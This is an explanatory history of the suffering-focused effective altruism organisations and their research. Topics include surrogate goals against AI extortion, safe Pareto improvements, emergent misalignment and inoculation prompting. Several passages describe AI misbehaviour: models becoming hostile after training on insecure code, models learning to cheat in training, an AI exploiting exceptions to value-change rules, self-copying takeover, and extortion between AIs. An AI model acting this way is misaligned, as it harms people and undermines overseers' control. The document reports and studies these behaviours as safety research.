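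Suppose a compassionate AI controls valuable resources, and a rival AI threatens to create a million suffering minds unless it receives a tenth of those resources. If the compassionate AI has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and the rival carries out the threat whenever it does, each threat leads to an expected 100,000 suffering minds. These numbers are invented.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving the threatened party an additional, meaningless goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If this goal matters as much to the compassionate AI as preventing the million suffering minds, the rival can threaten to make a sphere instead. The AI still gives in nine times out of ten, so the rival gains as much as before, but the tenth time the rival makes a platinum sphere rather than a million suffering minds.

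The AI still loses resources to extortion, and a malicious rival can still grow more powerful by extorting them. Baumann meant only to prevent the harm done when someone carries out a threat. Even this requires several conditions:

- **The new goal does not affect ordinary behaviour.** Platinum spheres of that size are so rare that the AI would not normally spend anything on preventing them. Alternatively, it could care about them only when someone makes them as a threat, but then it would have to tell threats from offers of trade, which is difficult.
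- **The rival does not threaten both goals at once.** The new goal should have nothing to do with the original one. It also helps if larger spheres are worse, so that a rival who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a larger sphere instead of adding a threat against people.
- **The rival believes that the AI has the new goal.** If it suspects a bluff, it will threaten people as before. Advanced AIs might be able to prove what their goals are, for instance by letting others run accurate simulations of them.
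- **The new threats are about as attractive to the rival as the old ones.** If they are more attractive, there will be more extortion. If they are less attractive, the rival might punish the AI for adopting the goal, and it would do so by harming people.

The last condition is hard to maintain because the cost of making a sphere changes with the price of platinum. Baumann added in a follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

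Yudkowsky independently thought of a similar safeguard but argued that it would not last, because an AI that really hated platinum spheres would have a reason to protect itself from threats involving them, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann answered that the AI could also value keeping its goals as they are, but admitted it was unclear how to build such a commitment.

### An experiment with language models

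Surrogate goals are the only early proposal that researchers have directly tested. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. CLR funded part of the work.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would normally give in to the first.

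Oesterheld and colleagues first tried explaining surrogate goals in the prompt. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples. Their third method split the task into three separate conversations, in which the model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten threat. The model sees no mention of surrogate goals in the third conversation, so it has no reason to treat the threat as harmless. A fourth method added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

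Fine-tuning and the three-step method both worked much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether models would try to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if they did not. The three-step method had little or no effect on the models' scores on standard tests of ability.

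This is good evidence that people can give a language model something that works like a surrogate goal, at least in simple cases. But the researchers had to do a lot to create a sensible starting point, because some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The experiments also used models that were old by 2026, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.

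A larger limitation is that the scenarios specified the company's threat rather than letting a real rival choose it. The experiment therefore could not show whether a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead. Real conflicts also offer more choices than giving in or refusing. For example, a business can answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it has no equivalent response to someone burning money.

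### What the foundation told donors in 2018

The Effective Altruism Foundation said in *Donation Recommendations 2018* that whether a donor prioritizes s-risks should depend on how much more weight the donor gives to suffering than to happiness, and on how likely s-risks are compared with very good futures. The foundation thought very good futures were more likely, but only by a factor of about 100.

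Suppose that a very bad future would contain as much suffering as a very good one would contain happiness, and that a donation could change the probability of either by the same proportion. On the foundation's estimate, a donor should then prioritize s-risks only if she gives suffering more than 100 times the weight of happiness. If her money has ten times the effect there because hardly anyone works on s-risks, a weight of more than 10 is enough. The foundation gave no calculation for its factor of 100, and a different guess would change these thresholds in proportion.

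EAF recommended itself first to donors who prioritized s-risks. It had an obvious interest in this advice, but it also acknowledged that it had found it difficult to identify projects it could be confident would reduce s-risks, and it thought research to find some was more urgent than funding specific projects. It also recommended MIRI and its own grantmaking fund, which listed fail-safe AI design among its priorities.

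EAF listed charities that try to widen people's moral concern only among its "other recommendations". It agreed that these charities probably reduced s-risks, since most of the victims would probably be digital minds, but it thought there were more direct ways to influence AI, such as technical work to make conflicts between AI systems less likely.

### Preventing conflict between AIs

That became the group's main subject in 2019. Clifton's research agenda, "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", distinguished between s-risks that arise from malevolence, accident and conflict. The Effective Altruism Foundation considered those from conflict among the most important, the most neglected and the easiest to reduce. It thought threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people with AI help, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

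The agenda covered how many powerful AIs there are likely to be, how they could make believable promises and how they could bargain without fighting. It also included experiments with existing AI systems and research on how human overseers behave. People with very different values could support this programme, since hardly anyone wants AIs to fight a war. EAF admitted, though, that it finished less written research in 2019 than it had planned.

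The ability to make binding promises could help AIs cooperate, but it could also cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource, and each can create a successor that will never accept less than 60 per cent of it. If each does this before learning what the other has done, their successors will together demand 120 per cent of the resource. Neither can back down, even though both would have preferred an even split to war.

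A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals are one example. Another is to bargain as before but simulate any war instead of fighting it, and accept the result. If a real war would destroy 40 of 100 units and leave each side with 30, a simulated war with the same result could leave each side with 50. The simulation would have to leave out any soldiers who could suffer, or it might cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

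A safer kind of conflict may encourage the parties to take more risks. An AI that would have demanded half might demand 60 per cent once it knows that no real war will follow, and its opponent would then have less reason to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé worked out conditions under which each side would still choose to take part. One condition is that each side can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, which may be hard in practice.

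DiGiovanni, who leads this work at CLR, thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he worries that people or early AIs will accidentally make this impossible. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to reach a human. This would do little harm if it worked as intended, but a misaligned AI could exploit any exception to such a rule.

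The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) discussed its proposals for AI companies with outside experts at a workshop in February 2026. The experts told CLR to clarify the theory further and to test models for clearly bad behaviour, and it has begun to do both. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to test whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). CLR wrote in its *Summer Update 2026* that very limited staff time was holding this work back. It did not report that any company had adopted a proposal.

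Other organisations now work on the same problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also tries to prevent conflict between AI systems, has funded CLR research on what makes AI spiteful. In March 2026 it held a seminar by a former CLR research fellow on safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026).

### Experiments on malicious AI

CLR's other main programme concerns AIs that behave as if they want to do harm. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, February 2025) argued that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depended on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. The plan was for CLR to become known among these groups as a leader in one area of research.

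The area turned out to be emergent misalignment. CLR collaborated on the original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that language models trained to write insecure code also became more likely to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting hostile views about humans. This happened much less if the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

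In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study led by CLR, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the effect. In one example, a model they trained on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers went on to answer new questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in French. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less.

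For emergent misalignment, they added an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. They tried this with examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The examples of unpopular tastes were harmless but had also made models misaligned. In all three cases, the instruction greatly reduced the bad behaviour after training, and the models still learned what the examples taught. But some later instructions, such as telling the model that it writes insecure code, can still bring out the bad behaviour.

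The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* calls malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for people concerned about s-risks. This makes sense, since an AI that wants to cause suffering could cause far more of it than an indifferent one. But a chatbot's hostile answers are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. CLR has also studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general, which would be more relevant to extortion. It had not published the results when the review came out.

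Inoculation prompting is the closest the group has come to having a leading AI company take up one of its ideas. CLR reports that Anthropic found, partly in concurrent work, that the method prevents models from learning to cheat in training and from becoming misaligned as a result. However, the method is useful to anyone who wants well-behaved AI, and it is not a fail-safe measure in Gloor's sense. It makes malice less likely to develop but does not limit the damage if a malicious AI escapes control.

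### Values and institutions

When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) turned to technical research, it left moral and political work largely to others. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation that has published work by Baumann and Vinding, develops the philosophy of suffering-focused ethics and studies political reforms, such as ways to reduce polarisation. CLR thinks such reforms could make compromise easier, so that even a minority who cared about powerless beings could prevent much of their suffering. The reforms could also make it harder for a cruel dictator to take power. These approaches do not depend on a detailed prediction of how AI will cause suffering, but they may come too late if a superintelligence soon fixes its values permanently.

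Some people who share these concerns have recently called for suffering-focused AI governance. They want policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, including that of animals and possible digital minds, and to check whether rules designed for other purposes, such as national security, would also reduce it. So far they have mostly offered principles and research questions. EAF's 2015 recommendation that ethics committees oversee research on brain-like computers remains a more concrete example of what this governance could require.

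## Relations with MIRI and LessWrong

The suffering-focused group took many of its ideas about AI from the rationalists around MIRI and LessWrong. Gloor's spam-minimising AI, like the paperclip maximizer, pursues one goal with every resource it can get. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described machines of this kind. The group also accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not in itself make a machine kind. The group shared MIRI's interest in decision theory, and Oesterheld used decision theory in his paper on cooperating with agents one can never meet.

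The group sometimes drew darker conclusions from the same premises. Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that gets one of them wrong might produce a worthless future. Althaus and Gloor cited him to support their claim that accidents are more likely to produce strong suffering than anything people would value highly.

The deeper disagreements were about values. Most rationalists expected a good future to be enormously valuable and wanted above all to secure it. Yudkowsky was also confident that animals don't suffer, whereas Tomasik thought even simple programs might suffer.

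### Tomasik's changing opinion of MIRI

Tomasik went "back and forth, back and forth" on whether MIRI did more good than harm. When he discovered the institute in 2006, he thought it neglected animals and suffering but was plausibly useful anyway, according to Reducing Suffering's *My Donations Past and Present*. In 2009 he gave it money to research a topic more relevant to suffering than the work it would otherwise have done.

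Over the next two years he came to fear that such donations did harm. The institute wanted to prevent extinction, and he wasn't sure that an AI with humane goals would cause less suffering than a paperclip maximizer. He went back to funding Vegan Outreach, a charity that encourages people to stop eating animals.

By 2014 Tomasik was recommending MIRI again, and rated its effect "very positive with high variance". He still listed it as unclear whether a friendly AI would be better than one that maximized paperclips. But Carl Shulman had persuaded him of the value of cooperation, which seems to be why he changed his mind about MIRI. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Tomasik saw this as a step towards a compromise between everyone's values, which he thought was probably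 the right thing to aim for. He also considered AI the catastrophic risk on which people who want less suffering and people who want more happiness were most likely to agree.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Tomasik with $26,010. Between 2009 and 2013 he gave $12,000 a year to charity, the most that Microsoft would match, so the 2009 gift and its match could account for nearly all of that total.

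### How suddenly superintelligence would arrive

For a long time Tomasik also accepted Yudkowsky's view that AI would probably have a "hard takeoff", in which a single project becomes superintelligent too fast for anyone else to keep up. He respected Yudkowsky's opinions and had not thought much about the details. In early 2014 a friend objected that human-level minds need a lot of computing power, so progress would be slow and would spread through society instead of staying with one team. After reading more about AI, Tomasik decided that this "soft takeoff" was more likely.

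One argument for a hard takeoff assumes that an AI's intelligence *I* grows at a steady rate *c* while people are building it. Once it can improve itself, it grows exponentially, at a rate of *kI*. Tomasik replied that the constants matter, because self-improvement is faster than human engineering only when *I* is greater than *c/k*. If engineers add 10 units of intelligence a year and an AI can improve itself by 5 per cent a year, it needs more than 200 units to improve itself faster than they can. Tomasik thought self-improvement might even be harder than human engineering, because engineers today work on something far less intelligent than they are.

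The engineers would presumably keep working after the AI started, so the two rates would add together and progress would be faster from then on. Whether that would look like a soft takeoff depended on *k*, which nobody knew.

Tomasik also argued that AI had advanced in small steps, and that better data often helped more than a better algorithm. An AI trying to overtake the world by itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, so he thought it might gain more by selling its services, as ambitious people do. He expected companies to sell partly general AI long before anyone reached the human level, so the rest of society would have powerful tools of its own by then.

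He conceded that speed and copying were perhaps the strongest arguments for a fast takeoff. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human might be worth 10,000 engineers. He expected far more people than that to be working on AI by then, but the AI could also copy itself. He thought that even an AI no smarter than a human might take over the world by spreading copies of itself across the internet.

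The disagreement affects what an altruist should do. If a few developers will decide everything, she should try to influence them, but if society as a whole shapes AI, governments and people without technical training matter too. Tomasik still agreed with the rationalists that one agent, or a stable alliance, would probably end up in control, because a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to be loyal.

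### Kaj Sotala and the poker money

Kaj Sotala, who wrote the 2017 paper on s-risks with Gloor, worked at MIRI before joining FRI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), he says he discovered Yudkowsky's writings while still at school. At MIRI he did research on strategy, including papers with Stuart Armstrong of FHI at Oxford on predicting AI. He left because MIRI turned to more mathematical work, which "wasn't exactly my strength", rather than over a dispute about suffering. He then finished his master's degree in computer science, and FRI, which had noticed his writings, got in touch.

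The two organisations stayed in contact. According to its *Annual Review 2017*, the Effective Altruism Foundation supported a workshop on reliable AI run by MIRIx Zürich, a local group linked to MIRI, where Max Daniel lectured. FRI also presented its research on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where people working on problems like MIRI's discussed their results. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, commented on Baumann's draft post on surrogate goals, which was later a runner-up for the AI alignment prize, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

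MIRI received much more money from the group's poker project, REG, than from Tomasik. MIRI lists $204,167 from REG. In 2017 the gambling site PokerStars, in partnership with REG, gave about $230,000 to MIRI and FHI together. That December three poker players, again with REG, offered to match up to $1 million in donations to ten organisations. MIRI (2017) announced that it had received the full $300,000 available to it, nearly half of its winter fundraiser's first target of $625,000. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. They were useful to MIRI but small next to the $15.9 million it has received from Open Philanthropy.

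The Effective Altruism Foundation recommended MIRI to donors in 2018 partly because of MIRI's work on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. The foundation thought this approach the most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes. It also believed that MIRI could use extra money better than other groups in the field. The first reason has mostly lapsed, since MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022 and that it has since concentrated on warning people about the race to superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, which sets out its case for the public, appeals to a widely endorsed statement about the risk of extinction.

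### What LessWrong made of s-risks

In June 2017, soon after Max Daniel's talk on s-risks in Boston, Sotala posted a link to the text on LessWrong. The post drew more than a hundred comments.

One longtime user called it the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from now on. They pictured possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, narrow peak represents AIs with good values, and around it lies a far deeper pit of AIs whose values are almost right. The user preferred the plain if humanity was more likely to end up in the pit than on the peak.

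Other users were puzzled that anyone found this new. One thought s-risks had always been conventional wisdom on the site and mentioned an old scandal, presumably "Roko's basilisk". That 2010 post described a future AI that might punish people who had not helped to build it, and Yudkowsky deleted it. Sotala answered that people had only argued about that one incident, and that he could not remember anyone concluding that such outcomes deserved research of their own. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor known for his work on decision theory, pointed to discussions from 2012 and reminded the enthusiastic user that they had taken part in them.

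Althaus asked whether his essay with Gloor, which had been on LessWrong since October 2016, had failed to explain the idea. One enthusiastic reader said they had seen similar articles, but that the newer post was the first that "shook me". Another blamed the unfamiliar vocabulary of earlier posts and thought "s-risk" was a catchy name.

The most detailed objections came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. By those estimates, work on s-risks is the better choice only for someone who considers them more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction. The enthusiast had suggested a million times. Christiano agreed that a ratio that high would favor work on s-risks, but thought it came from averaging in the wrong way.

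Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a given amount of energy can produce as much happiness as suffering, and a 75 per cent chance that it can produce a million times as much suffering as happiness. (Christiano put the chance of equal efficiency above 25 per cent, and the other numbers are invented.) The average ratio of suffering to happiness is about 750,000. But if the energy produces one unit of suffering in both cases, it produces an average of about 0.25 units of happiness, so expected suffering is only about four times expected happiness. Christiano's point is a good reason to distrust the million-to-one ratio, but it does not establish the four-to-one ratio, because fixing the amount of happiness instead gives 750,000 again, and it isn't obvious which of the two to fix.

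Shulman defended the view that happiness could match suffering. He agreed that torture is currently easier to produce than bliss. He argued that evolution had to make shortcuts to pleasure hard to find because animals look for them, whereas no animal looks for shortcuts to pain. Somebody with full control over a nervous system would not face that obstacle. He added that a person who had never been able to feel pain as unpleasant should still object to torture, and that by the same reasoning, people should not dismiss pleasures greater than any they have known. The enthusiast was not persuaded, and doubted that people today would want to hand the universe to minds altered in this way.

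Christiano also challenged the group on its own terms, arguing that someone who cared only about suffering might want fewer civilisations that hate suffering, including ours. He thought almost all s-risks involved such civilisations, since nobody would threaten to create suffering unless the victim cared about it. Wei Dai found it just as plausible that such civilisations would reduce suffering overall, and wanted to keep humanity going until it understood ethics and decision theory well enough to judge.

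Gloor remarked that this advice to wait does not suit everyone equally, because people who put suffering first have a reason to get others to think about their values now, while people who expect good futures to matter most have a reason to recommend patience. But he was more cautious than the group's new admirer. He endorsed putting s-risks first only for people who value reducing suffering much more than promoting happiness, and he expected most of the suffering in the "pit" to be accidental and therefore much less intense than it could be.

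The dispute about takeoff also came up. One commenter considered war the most plausible cause of astronomical suffering but expected an intelligence explosion to leave a single AI in charge, with nobody to fight. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still live in many competing societies.

Some readers objected to the group's concern for animals. Daniel had described s-risks as comparable in severity to factory farming but even larger in scope. Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad things were for each individual. One user nevertheless called the comparison "a direct ticket to the loony bin" and defended factory farms as an efficient way to produce food. Another pointed out that the comparison relied on the audience already agreeing about animals. Using it was an avoidable mistake, because many people who don't care about chickens would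 still object to a future full of tormented people.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky treated the same danger as a problem of AI design. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), a page on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, he calls an outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He says designers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to such an outcome, so that no small error could turn one into the other.

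The AI in Tomasik's SignFlip violates this principle because it contains a complete description *V* of human values. Anyone who wants to extort something from the AI could also use *V* to find the most effective threat.

Yudkowsky first considers giving the AI a decoy by making it believe that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If a sign error reversed the AI's goals, it would cover the universe with such paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But, as with surrogate goals, a working AI would have a reason to get rid of the decoy, because this disaster would be unlikely if the AI didn't hate the paper. Yudkowsky suggests choosing a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI has an ordinary reason to keep disliking it. The dislike would have to be mild enough that the AI did not spend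 all its effort on preventing the event.

In his post on surrogate goals, Baumann was more optimistic about decoys. He thought the problem might disappear for an AI that uses updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best policy for every situation it might face. If the best policy is to treat threats about platinum spheres as seriously as threats about people, the AI will follow it without changing its goals, so it has no artificial goal to delete. This could help against extortion but not against a sign error, since the AI's real goal would still be *V*.

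Baumann also quotes a solution by Armstrong that deals with sign errors. The designers pick two excellent outcomes, score one at 1 and the other at −1, and score everything else at 0. The AI should then aim for an excellent outcome whether it maximises or minimises its score. This works only under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, and the designers would still have to describe both excellent outcomes correctly.

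Yudkowsky preferred never to give an early AI a full description of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse. A sign error might still kill everyone, but the AI would not contain the information needed to work out what is worse than death.

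He did not think designers could keep this kind of distance from ordinary catastrophes. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34, and designers can only try to prevent the error. The worst outcomes are a much narrower set, because an AI has to aim at them specifically, so he thought it reasonable to avoid every design close to one that would produce them, even if the chance of such an outcome is tiny.

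In comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, one reader objected that an AI that gives death and everything worse the same label would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. If it had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would treat them as equally bad. This matters less if the AI only does limited jobs and people make such choices themselves. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since even valuing a cheeseburger means preferring it to having none. This objection is harder to answer because, although the single label hides some information, an AI that knew a lot about people could probably work out the rest. Yudkowsky also admits that simple errors might still lead it to people's true values.

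### Whether Yudkowsky got the idea from FRI

Members of the group had written about related ideas before Yudkowsky last updated his page in December 2017. Althaus explained near misses in 2014, and Gloor's essay on fail-safe measures came out in June 2016. Yudkowsky could easily have come across this work, since the two organisations were in contact and Daniel's talk had prompted a long discussion on the forum Yudkowsky founded.

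Yudkowsky's page does not cite any of this work, however, or use the term "s-risk". The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had reason to claim some credit, says that he considered an idea similar to surrogate goals "independently", and Oesterheld's 2016 version was unpublished. It is therefore more likely that Yudkowsky came up with the decoy on his own. The origin of the broader principle is less certain, but he need not have got it from FRI, because LessWrong users had been discussing astronomical suffering since at least 2012.

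Influence in the other direction is easier to document. Baumann's post discusses Yudkowsky's page, and Tomasik took the cosmic ray in SignFlip from that page. In the same essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik advises people who worry about near misses to push for research on avoiding them, including Yudkowsky's principle, rather than try to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole.

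## Relations with Oxford and the large funders

The Oxford philosophers were closer in their ethics to the suffering-focused group than most of the rationalists were. Several were utilitarians or sympathetic to utilitarianism, and they thought software could matter morally. But they expected a large future to be extremely good, and they thought it most important that humanity survive to reach it. They and their allies also had far more money and many more readers than the group did.

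### Suffering minds inside an AI

The idea of "mind crime", in which an AI simulates people to study them and then deletes them, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI doing this to trillions of conscious simulations, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. He compared this to genocide and thought it could have far more victims than any in history. He also suggested that an AI might blackmail someone who cared about simulated minds by threatening to mistreat them. Tomasik had been writing about suffering in simulations since 2011, but Bostrom's book reached a much larger audience.

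Bostrom returned to the subject with Carl Shulman in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021). They argued that engineers might create minds that cost less to run than humans, think faster, multiply almost instantly and feel much more intense pleasure. Such minds could get far more wellbeing from the same resources, so a classical utilitarian would want to give them nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom warned that ignoring these minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe and naively giving in to all their claims could be a disaster for humans.

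They suggested that digital minds could have 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the rest. A utilitarian would get almost everything she wanted. Humans could also do very well, because digital minds would make the economy much larger. If it grew to a million times its present size, the humans' 0.01 per cent would still be a hundred times everything people produce today.

This is the kind of compromise Tomasik had argued for, partly under Shulman's influence. But it mostly concerns minds with a great capacity for happiness. People who put suffering first care much less about how to share resources with happy minds than about how to avoid creating miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom also called for planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create, and the group could support that without reservation.

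### Dangerous readers and missing readings

If the future will contain more bad than good, extinction may look like an improvement. Some people at Oxford and among the funders worried that a reader of the group's essays might draw this conclusion and act on it, or that the public would think effective altruists wanted everyone dead.

The second worry had some basis. A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's post *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* called FRI a "pseudo-think tank" that promoted mass killing, and accused the Centre of promoting terrorism by endorsing it. The accusation was false. The group rejected violence, and Gloor wrote on FRI's mission page that it also valued happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals. One angry comment is weak evidence of public opinion, but it shows how the group's views could embarrass its allies.

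The suffering-focused group complained that introductions to effective altruism left its view out. Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who had become a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm, looked at a syllabus that the Centre for Effective Altruism had compiled for university teachers. The section on the far future listed seven texts, three of them by the Centre's own trustees. Knutsson found that all but one, a neutral survey, essentially agreed about the ethics, and that none was by a pessimist such as the philosopher David Benatar. In 2016 he had asked for one of Tomasik's essays to be added to another reading list. The compiler said he had added it, but Knutsson later could not find it there.

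80,000 Hours, the Oxford careers organisation, discussed a view that many in the group found attractive, that there is no moral reason to create happy people. It asked readers to imagine choosing between creating someone with an amazing life and someone whose life is barely worth living. The amazing life seems the better choice, but if creating a happy person is always neutral, the two options seem equally good. A defender can answer that nobody needs to create a person, but anyone who is going to should create the happier one. Philosophers had already published views that avoid the objection, but 80,000 Hours cited no one who argued for the asymmetry.

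There had been some attempts at agreement. Knutsson recalls that Gloor and MacAskill once discussed a middle position for effective altruists that would count suffering perhaps two or three times as much as happiness, but he doesn't know whether they agreed on anything. That weighting would have changed little in practice, since the foundation itself thought in 2018 that very good futures were about 100 times as likely as very bad ones.

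The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that people working on s-risks and people working on existential risks had collaborated little until 2018. In response to feedback it had asked for, EAF decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The participants rated the workshop about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

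### The guidelines of 2019

EAF negotiated mainly with Nick Beckstead, whose roles connected most of the organisations on the other side. He was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a research associate at FHI. In his dissertation he had argued that if humanity may survive for millions of years or longer, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.

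EAF drafted a set of communication guidelines in March 2019, and Beckstead wrote a matching set in response. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, began with three beliefs that they thought dangerous in combination:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do what seems best by one's own calculations, even against common sense and the values of most other people.
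- One should take one's ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism, so Vollmer and colleagues did not want to discourage it in general. They already argued against acting alone on one's own calculations but expected some readers to do so anyway, so they asked suffering-focused writers to promote the first belief less.

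In practice this meant writing about ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Writers who still wanted to discuss the larger question were told to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their own position. Vollmer and colleagues suggested citing several works, including Beckstead's dissertation. They also advised writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader, to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and to consider sharing risky material privately instead of publishing it. This advice covered scholarly publications, blogs and talks. But they told writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty over cooperation when the two conflicted.

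They warned about texts that make destroying the world seem praiseworthy or bring the option to mind, and linked to two philosophical works, apparently as examples. Metzinger, who had co-written EAF's 2015 paper on AI, wrote one of them, an essay about a benevolent superintelligence that decides it would be best for humans not to exist. The other was Knutsson's "The World Destruction Argument".

The guidelines also explain why the definition of an s-risk changed that year. Vollmer and colleagues wanted a definition that covered only the outcomes with the highest expected badness, just as the definition of an existential risk leaves out small losses of potential.

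Beckstead (2019) addressed the other side in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority. He asked writers to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still go badly and might contain great suffering, for example because of failures in AI alignment or conflicts between AI systems. He also asked them to point out when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average, or that it matters whether many happy generations come to exist. He recommended mentioning ways to reduce astronomical harms, but only when the writer was comfortable doing so and the audience was likely to be receptive. He put this recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF.

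The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Applied Rationality all endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, an academic research centre, seems to have had reservations about endorsing them. Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, mentioned these reservations in a message to Knutsson. Knutsson also declined to endorse the guidelines, partly because he was an academic.

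### Whether it was a fair exchange

When EAF published both sets of guidelines in December 2019, a commenter on the EA Forum called the trade asymmetric. The commenter argued that classical utilitarians give up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since they already think it would be terrible, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other director, replied that both sets recommend discussing moral uncertainty, and that balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism anyway.

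The commenter was largely right about the texts. Beckstead did ask people to flag their moral assumptions and recommended four works on s-risks as background reading. But he did not suggest that they cite arguments for suffering-focused ethics, whereas Vollmer and colleagues named several opposing works for their own writers to cite.

EAF may still have gained more than it gave up. By its own account, most researchers who focused on suffering thought, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would probably be very good. EAF therefore gave up the chance to promote a pessimistic view that most of them did not hold, and its practical concerns reached a much larger audience. The people who lost most were those who did hold that view, such as strict negative utilitarians, and those who thought spreading suffering-focused values mattered more than research on s-risks.

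It was also unclear how much the guidelines ruled out. The commenter asked whether people could still argue, honestly and politely, for working on something other than preventing extinction, and Vollmer thought that would be fine. He was more hesitant about advocating voluntary human extinction, which he said might inspire riskier writing, depending on how people framed it.

### A million dollars

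In July 2019, the same month EAF sent the guidelines to Knutsson, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year, $1 million grant to EAF for research and general operations. Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but that such speculative work could be counterproductive if people did not communicate about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, although it was unambiguously positive about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees to put more emphasis on objectives shared by people with different values.

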